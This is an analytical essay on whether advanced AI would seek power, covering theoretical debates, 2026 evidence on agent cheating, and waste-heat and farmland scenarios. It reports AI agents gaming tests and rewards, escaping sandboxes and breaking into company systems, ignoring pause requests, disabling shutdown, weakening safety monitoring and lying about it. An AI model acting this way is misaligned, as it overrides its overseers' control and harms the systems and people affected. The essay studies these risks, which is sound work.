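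Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces optimality with "retargetability". Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. That includes any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, even if it doesn't always choose the best one. The result is still about how many possible settings lead to power-seeking, and doesn't establish which settings training would produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar assume that a system has learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they show that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new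 situation.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that if something would help with many goals, many agents will probably pursue it. The philosopher Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion pounds would help most people with their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because they would rather spend their time on other things and would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what it would take, the risks and the alternatives.

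Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random draw. If the AI faces a single choice between two acts, with no later choices, decision theory doesn't predict which it will choose, because each act is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose that in the decision tree the AI stays on, but a roll of the dice, rather than the AI, selects A, B or C. The value of staying on is then the average of three random values, which is as likely to be below the value of O as above it. The three-in-four result therefore depends on the AI's control over what happens later, and the number of possible futures is not enough by itself.

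Gallow does find some biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, which may count against self-improvement, since its results are hard to predict. Another is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can choose A or B if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose A if it changes them. Even if the agent also cares how it came to have A, two of the three possible results are available only if it keeps its desires. If the values of the three results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three.

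There is also a bias towards choices that lead to more choices, as the decision tree illustrates, but Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Similarly, a world without people might offer an AI fewer decisions, because other agents keep creating new decisions for it to make. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, and that the true part does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

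The roulette game is contrived, and a permanent shutdown ends an agent's choices. Gallow's results therefore weaken the claim about shutdown less than they weaken the claims about resources and power.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that whether an agent has reason to seek extreme resources depends on the alternative. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with vast resources than with none, but an agent can usually acquire a moderate amount, which for many goals is just as good. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. To show how misleading an unstated alternative can be, Sharadin argues that a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people whatever he wants from life, where the unstated alternative is cooking and eating poison.

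Bostrom could reply, as he did with recounting paperclips, that extra resources still make success slightly more likely. A million dollars could pay for a second shopper, which might raise the chance of getting the gum from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent. But even a small penalty for using extra resources would outweigh that gain, as it did with the recounts. Sharadin's objection is therefore strong against the claim that nearly all goals call for extreme resources, but much weaker against an unbounded objective, since the pi machine can calculate more digits with every computer it adds. The claim that different goals lead to seeking extreme resources thus depends heavily on the second link of the chain.

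Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

| Thorstad's name for the claim | What it says |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things would help with a wide range of goals. |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. |

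The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. But many writers argue only for Goal Realization, the claim that these things would help agents achieve their goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals could be similar. If it gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea, it would be misaligned but have no reason to take over the world. It would have such a reason only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that this concern hardly counted.

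Thorstad also thinks the theorem about shutdown supports the wrong part of the argument. It may help explain why people would struggle to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why a system would try to disempower them in the first place.

### Trained systems are not random draws

Thorstad's most damaging objection concerns the reshuffling of rewards. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives him the values of a robber, but nobody would infer that he was close to being one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most reshufflings of his values favour a crime, but he is still no more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that the same applies to an AI that can learn values, even imperfectly, from reasonably well-chosen training.

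He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state with "Dreamland", a closed network of states in which an agent only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states, and the agent can settle in any of them, a random ranking of all 100 outcomes puts the original A, B or C first only 3% of the time. Taken literally, the theorem then suggests that offering every AI a large Dreamland would be an easy safety measure. This might fail because a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then counting states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, which also undermines the original result.

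Defenders could say that differences in the outside world matter to many more goals than differences between sheep do. That is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to avoid such assumptions. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the problem, noting that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one.

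The best reply is that training selects behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change, as with the warehouse robot that had learned to fetch red labels. Krakovna and Kramar's approach is therefore more relevant to trained systems than a count of all possible goals, but it still needs an account of which goals training favours among those that fit the training data. If training reliably favours goals that include respect for human control, it is not very alarming that many other goals also fit.

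Thorstad expects broadly trained language models to generalise better than the simple agents in the standard examples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that the model could recognise the intended limits of the instruction, and weaker evidence about what a capable system would do if it could act. (Tests of how models behave when they can act are a separate body of evidence.)

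### When almost any goal favours power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose a new position lets an agent do everything it could do before and also shift the probabilities a little further in every direction. Any agent that maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the new position.

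Gallow had warned that results like this can be trivial, since power with no downside is useful only in the sense that birthday candles with no downside are. Tarsney answers that such an agent would also give something up or take some risk to reach the stronger position, so the result does help predict its behaviour. But he concedes that real choices are rarely like this, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

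He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome completely. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the second, because its chance of success is 25 per cent instead of 11 per cent.

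The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility would never prefer another position to it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well or seeking that power would mean giving up a great deal. Convergence therefore predicts much more about a system that could overpower everyone than about a system with many rivals, whose bids for power would be risky and rarely lead to anything like complete control. Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard.

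Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but would each give way if anyone suggested different ones, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want incompatible things and will not defer to one another. Whether an AI comes into conflict with people therefore depends on what its goals require.

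### From a reason to a bid for control

Whether a bid for control is worthwhile depends on what the agent expects from each result. Let C be the value it gets by continuing to cooperate, W the value if it tries to take control and wins, and L the value if it tries and loses. If W is greater than both C and L, trying has the higher expected value when the chance of success is above

(C − L)/(W − L).

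Some invented numbers show how much this threshold can vary.

| Agent | C | W | L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains enormously from more resources | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | More than 0.1% |
| Already has nearly all it wants | 99 | 100 | 0 | More than 99% |
| Has nearly all it wants, and defeat costs little | 99 | 100 | 98 | More than 50% |
| Gains enormously, but after 20 years, and halves the value of each year's delay | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | Never worthwhile |

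The agent in the top row is closest to the one in the classic argument. Its objective keeps rewarding additional resources, so it accepts very poor odds. An agent with the same beliefs and abilities but an easily satisfied objective would need to be nearly certain of winning. Conflict also harms the winner, for example by damaging equipment or losing people's cooperation. If victory used up two units of what the agent in the second row values, W would fall to 98, and even certain victory would not justify the attempt.

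The bottom row shows why planning horizons matter. Bostrom argues that discounting the future would not stop an agent from expanding indefinitely, because the agent would discount the resources needed to launch a probe in the distant future by the same factor as the resources the probe would bring back. This argument works when the agent uses resources only shortly before it gains more. It doesn't apply to an impatient agent that has to give something up now to gain control in 20 years.

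If an agent expects its operators to switch it off soon, cooperation also leads to shutdown, so C may be no higher than L, and the threshold falls to zero. If the agent's objective gives value to what it could do afterwards, any chance of staying on is worth taking, even for an agent that would never have risked a comfortable position to gain control of anything else. This doesn't apply to a system that has finished its task and gains nothing by continuing, or to one whose objective gives enough weight to obeying the people who want to switch it off.

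## Do today's AI systems behave this way?

The maximiser in the theorems has one fixed objective and always takes the best action for it. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are language models. They acquire their behaviour over several stages of training, and nobody writes a single objective into them. Researchers disagree about whether they have goals at all, but these models now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so there is evidence about how they behave.

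### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A network that does this well can continue a physics lecture, a love letter or a villain's speech, depending on how the text begins. Many researchers therefore think of it as a simulator, which imitates whichever character the text calls for and has no aim that carries over from one text to the next.

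The developer then turns the network into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the network so that the second model scores its answers highly. The score is a proxy, so it can diverge from its target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, treats any such gap as something to measure case by case, because behaviour can improve, stay the same or get worse when the score improves.

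Developers increasingly add reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as repairing a program. The model uses tools over many steps and earns a reward if the result passes a check. This stage of training matters most for the argument about catastrophe because it strengthens whatever led to success, including methods the designers would have rejected if they had noticed them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a model can adapt too closely to its training environment and so generalise less well.

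An agent is a language model with software that lets it act. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that takes a goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks, uses tools, looks at the results and revises its plan until it succeeds or has to stop. People check on it far less often than it acts. While it works, such a system is goal-directed in the sense that matters here, because it changes its plan when something blocks it.

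Sceptics say that an AI agent's goal comes from its instructions and lasts only as long as the task. An agent told to book a train ticket stops once it has the ticket, and the same model can later act as a maths tutor. *Loss of control*, the case for working on AI risk by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replies that goal-like behaviour is enough for the argument, just as knowing a self-driving car's destination helps us predict its turns. It accepts that a narrow goal tied to one task is much less dangerous than a broad, lasting one, though a capable system might pursue broader goals to do better at a narrow task.

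### Runaway behaviour in simple tasks

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models given a limited goal stay within the limit, as they should if they only follow instructions. The researchers used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. They ran each model ten times on four text-only tasks of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the full history, including its rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

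In the easiest task, the models had to keep a single fluctuating quantity near a target, and both usually succeeded. They began to fail when they had to manage two independent quantities, each with a target of 100 and a penalty for straying more than 10 units from it. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both in range for about 40 steps, then continued adding to one that was already high enough and finished 227 units above the target. In another, its additions grew by five at a time until it was adding 325 units in one step, and the quantity ended almost 11,000 units too high.

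In another task, the models could divide up to ten units per step between two running totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it gave everything to the first total, which finished at 1,076 while the second finished at 154. The models did better when told that they needed to balance the totals, but some failures remained. In the remaining task, harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little.

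A real maximiser would not have behaved as the models did in these runs, although the runs resemble a small version of the paperclip story. When GPT-4o mini added 325 units, it earned 325 points for the addition and lost about 110,000 for the excess. By the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku's run, adding ten units to the first total was worth about 0.9 points, while adding them to the second would have been worth about 6.3. The model was also losing 460 points per step because the two totals were unbalanced. Neither model was exploiting a badly chosen proxy, because the behaviour its designers wanted would also have scored best.

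A later revision of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly continued the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. It does not explain why this happened only with more than one objective. If the explanation is right, the failure is self-reinforcing repetition, and a system failing this way would not necessarily find a way round an obstacle. The experiment is relevant to the second link of the chain because it shows that a bounded instruction does not guarantee bounded behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs to illustrate types of failure and did not report how often each type occurred.

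More capable models can also go wrong on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such tasks, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the model running out of room for its history, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't explain them.

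*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents kept to their goal much more steadily when told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, even under pressure to do something else. But these agents often drifted too when researchers gave them the records of weaker agents that had drifted from the goal. An agent that keeps to its goal more steadily would be more useful, but it could also be harder to correct.

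### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with deliberate flaws, such as a chance for the model to tamper with the reward or influence its own evaluation. Language models trained in them by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

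Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its partner, and it then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, including one that involved dividing money with someone else.

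Neither experiment measured whether reinforcement learning makes models seek resources or avoid shutdown, so the evidence about instrumental goals is indirect. The experiments show that reward can strengthen unwanted ways of reaching a goal, and that some of the effects spread beyond the training task.

How often this matters in practice depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the spread of Gray Swan's results.

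| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5). Even so, the results count against the idea that more capable models must cheat more, since some of the strongest models were among those that cheated least. Developers can evidently reduce the problem. But the tasks tested were ordinary, and an agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs would still cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks.

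According to 80,000 Hours, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in May 2026 that models in test environments were more likely to cheat on harder tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

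Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Among agents told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

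Complaints from users suggest that cheating is a small part of a wider problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43 per cent of the reports as overeagerness and 6 per cent as reward hacking, and rated 3.4 per cent of them as severe. The project has not verified the reports, and people rarely post about agents that behave well, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common misbehaviour is.

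For the second link, this is good evidence that current training can produce systems whose working objective differs from what people want. It is much weaker evidence that the objective is unbounded, because an agent that cheats on a test usually stops once it has passed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. The environments should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research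 model. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board.

OpenAI traces much of this to agents that did not give up. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. As some agents spent more effort on reasoning, they tried riskier methods. Earlier training probably contributed, because attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during one training run, and the training process reinforced them.

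Many of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But they had read that the test also checked whether a solver had used the intended method, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that requirement. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the extra effort did not improve their scores. Bostrom's machine behaves similarly when it keeps working after it has made its paperclips, but it does so because it can never be quite sure that it has succeeded. The agents were acting on a specific mistaken belief about the test, which a clear statement of the rules might have corrected.

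The incident is also the clearest support from real systems for the third link. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and other capabilities that might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to do this, and it fits the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts. But the agents did not act as a single, well-organised system. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. When one agent held back from an action it recognised as unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes to do so. OpenAI uses the episode to illustrate how agents could lead one another into behaviour nobody intended.

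Experts interpret these events very differently. Buckley, interviewed by Live Science, compares the models to a dog told to fetch a ball when the garden gate has been left open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly thinks a language model produced a quirky but rational plan for the goal in its prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the same events as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend.

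These readings mostly agree on the facts. The sceptics are right that the models did not need an agenda of their own, but the classic argument never required one, since the paperclip machine also pursues the goal it was built with. According to NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos thinks models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. The comparison with the dog omits the fact that one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution.

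### Persistence and lasting goals

An agent that will not give up on a task pursues its goal too strongly, but the goal may disappear when the task ends. A lasting goal would influence the system's behaviour across unrelated tasks, and the system would sometimes do worse at its present task to gain influence later. These problems need different remedies. Developers can give an overly persistent agent an acceptable way to report failure, or train it to respect limits, but a system with a lasting goal might go along with such training while people were watching.

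Most of the 2026 evidence is consistent with agents simply persisting at their tasks. In early July, OpenAI repaired a system that the agents had overloaded, and the repair happened to wipe their message board. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had set up another. This could have happened without a plan that survived the repair, if training had produced a model whose copies tended to look for help in the same way. OpenAI had seen unauthorised communication increase during an earlier training run.

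A model can avoid shutdown for a similarly narrow reason. 80,000 Hours describes controlled tests in which models, without being told to, disabled their own shutdown mechanisms so that they could finish a task. This is the pi machine's instrumental reasoning on a small scale. But an agent that only wants to finish today's task gains very little from permanent control of the world, so it would attempt a takeover only if it were very likely to succeed.

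Some cases are harder to classify. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. Later that month, ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. The agent may have made the false denial to protect its task or to protect a goal that outlasts it, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which.

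There are theoretical reasons to think that training could produce either kind of goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives that would all earn high rewards in training. A model might want reward for its whole current task, or reinforcement for each action, or for people to keep deploying it. The last of these could outlive any single task. In an online essay, Anders suggests that lasting goals might also come from the way people write about AI. Text usually refers to a model by name, as one thing, and developers train it to have a consistent character, so a model might come to pursue reward for all its running copies. These are hypotheses, and nobody has yet established which is right.

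The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). Apollo found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will shape future models. This reasoning extends beyond the current task and resembles the goal protection that Bostrom derived from first principles. But the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo worries that the same reasoning could preserve a bad goal, though it did not report finding one. A month earlier, Syed and colleagues still considered deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to hide a different goal, largely theoretical at present levels of capability.

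### Could these systems take control?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks from advanced AI, concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists what they would have to do much better, including planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

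The later events show progress on several of these. The July agents gained access to two companies' systems and worked together for days, although they coordinated badly. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a UK safety evaluation in August found that agents based on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online. According to 80,000 Hours, METR had noted in May that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of a system trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power. The cases of weakened monitoring, whatever caused them, now cast doubt on the claim about human control. The claim about long-term power has held up better, because even the July agents that collected broadly useful access did so as part of an effort to pass a test.

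This makes the fourth link, the failure to notice or stop a system in time, easier to believe, though it doesn't overturn the verdict on permanent loss of control. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the agents' communication and internet use in late May, but the people who handled the first outage in July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, and OpenAI connected the two on 20 July. Its staff were still able to stop the test runs and lock away the model.

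## How could people die without being the target?

In the last step of a side-effect scenario, people die because machines use up, overheat or poison something that people need and machines can do without, though no AI plans to kill anyone. Today's AI systems are nowhere near able to do this. The scenarios assume that an economy of machines mines, manufactures and repairs without human workers, that it keeps growing for years, and that people can no longer stop it.

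### What people need and machines do not

Nearly everyone depends on farmland, directly or through animals that eat its crops. People also need breathable air, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures. In extremely hot and humid weather, sweat stops evaporating, and even a healthy person resting in the shade can die within hours. Farming and the water supply depend on insects that pollinate crops, soil organisms that recycle nutrients and wetlands that filter water.

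Machines need electricity, minerals and some way to get rid of heat. Solar panels work just as well over dead soil as over living soil, and robots don't need air to breathe. Chip factories need very pure air and water, but they purify their own supply. Warming of 12 °C would make large parts of the Earth too hot for people, but would mostly be a minor problem for machines. A heat engine's maximum efficiency, for example, is 1 − C/H, where C is the temperature of its surroundings and H is the temperature of its hot part, both in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). If H is 900 kelvin, 12 °C of warming lowers the maximum efficiency from 68 to about 67 per cent.

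This difference becomes dangerous only once machines can maintain themselves. As long as mines, ports and repair shops depend on human workers, the economy would soon stop if those workers starved.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a lorry or a computer. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If human activity adds an amount of heat H to the absorbed sunlight A, the average surface temperature settles at

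T = 288 × (1 + H/A)^¼ kelvin,

where 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, is roughly today's average. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this relationship to work out how long a planet could support a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. By the paper's figures, the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much. Waste heat therefore warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree now, and the greenhouse gases people have added have a heating effect nearly 70 times as large. The table applies the formula to repeated doublings of energy use, assuming all the energy comes from sources that add heat.

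| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 2.14% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 640 | 0.5% | 0.4 °C | 162 | 23 |
| 9 | 10,300 | 8.5% | 5.9 °C | 292 | 42 |
| 10 | 20,500 | 17% | 11.5 °C | 324 | 46 |
| 12 | 82,200 | 68% | 40 °C | 389 | 55 |

Heat output would have to double slightly more than nine times to equal a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which would warm the planet by about 7 °C. Most of the damage comes in the last few doublings, so an economy could grow thirtyfold with hardly any effect on temperature, then make the planet unrecognisable within four or five more doublings.

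Balbi and Lingam take their thresholds for harm from other research. In one set of simulations, rapid warming of about 6 °C was enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, because species that could stand the heat lost others they depended on. Another study found that 12 °C of warming would make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At around 42 °C, the planet could start to lose its water. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, so the real warming would probably be greater.

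How much heat energy use adds to the Earth depends on the source of the energy as well as the amount. Burning coal or using uranium or the heavy hydrogen needed for fusion adds heat because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Sunlight that a satellite collects and beams down also adds heat, because it would otherwise have missed the Earth. Panels on the ground use sunlight that would have reached the Earth anyway, and most of it would have turned into heat, so they add heat only if they are darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add about 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy they supplied, because the Earth reflects about 30 per cent of sunlight. Real panels would add more. A black panel that turned a quarter of the light into electricity would add 1.2 units of heat per unit of electricity,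 compared with 2.5 for a fusion plant that was 40 per cent efficient.

Fossil fuels and uranium could not sustain such an economy for long. After nine doublings, all the coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory would last about two years. The heavy hydrogen in seawater holds more than twenty million times as much energy as that inventory. The scenario therefore needs either fusion, which is not yet a practical source of power, or a huge industry in space.

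The estimate also assumes that growth continues. World energy use has grown by about 2.14 per cent a year since 1964, and at that rate nine doublings would take almost three centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith also consider growth of 15 per cent, which would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, points out that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before then. But the 67-year figure applies 15 per cent growth to all energy use, when that is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which made up only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use in 2024. If only AI's demand grew that fast, starting from roughly 0.05 terawatts, it would reach the nine-doubling level in about 80 years, compared with 42 if all energy use did. Starting 400 times lower adds only four decades, so the estimate depends far more on how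 long the growth can last than on how little energy AI uses now.

An economy without human workers might grow much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (Binder, 2026) uses US records of what industries buy from each other to calculate how quickly such an economy could double in size with existing technology. It puts the shortest possible doubling time at 7 months, or 17 months if the economy ran on present-day solar panels. Nine doublings at the faster rate would take a little over five years. However, that rate relies on fossil fuels, whose carbon dioxide would do great harm before waste heat mattered. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year.

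Binder's figures are upper limits because they assume that the economy reinvests all its output in its own growth. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the calculations show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, from the same series, acknowledges that most economists expect a few percentage points of growth from AI at best. An economy that served people's wants would also have little reason to reinvest everything for nine doublings, since its customers would want to consume some of the output. The waste-heat route therefore depends heavily on an unbounded objective or something with the same effect.

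Heat is only one by-product of industry, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks industrial by-products matter more than any plan to harvest the Sun.

### Farmland

Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for present energy use to double roughly eight times. An economy that relied on them would run out of land before it used a tenth as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight. Long before that, it would compete with people for the land they need to produce food.

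A hectare of land can bring in far more revenue from electricity than from wheat. Binder's design is a thin plastic film, not yet made commercially, that would supply an average of 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, or about 3,500 megawatt-hours per hectare each year. At round prices of $40 per megawatt-hour for electricity and $250 a tonne for wheat, a hectare would bring in $140,000 a year from electricity, or $2,000 from a good wheat yield of 8 tonnes. The price of electricity would have to fall below about 60 cents per megawatt-hour for wheat to bring in more. Today's solar farms, which have gaps between the rows, might produce a quarter as much electricity as the film, but that would still bring in $35,000. The gap in profit is smaller than the gap in revenue because panels cost far more than seed.

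People want only so much electricity, so solar farms have not replaced wheat fields. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying all the energy humanity now uses would take about 500,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Spain. If energy use doubled five times, it would take 16 million square kilometres, about as much land as all the world's crops occupy. Builders would have good reason to start with deserts, which are sunnier and cheaper, but they might take farmland near factories while there was still plenty of empty desert, because long power lines take a lot of energy to make. Binder estimates that a system with storage that sends its power 3,000 kilometres takes more than six times as much energy to build as one next to its users.

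Food prices would rise as farmland disappeared, and hungry people would bid against the solar companies. A person eating only grain needs about 270 kilograms a year, so the 8-tonne field feeds about 30 people. To match the $140,000 from electricity, each of them would have to pay about $4,700 a year. Many people in rich countries could afford that, but billions elsewhere could not. If there were so many panels that the price of electricity fell to $4 per megawatt-hour, each person would have to pay about $470 a year.

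People who own farmland don't have to outbid anyone to use it. There are about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person in the world, and someone who owned that much good land could feed themselves from a sixth of it. So even if the machines earned more per hectare, that would not be enough to starve humanity. People would also have to lose their incomes and their land, or the legal power to keep it.

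### How farming could disappear

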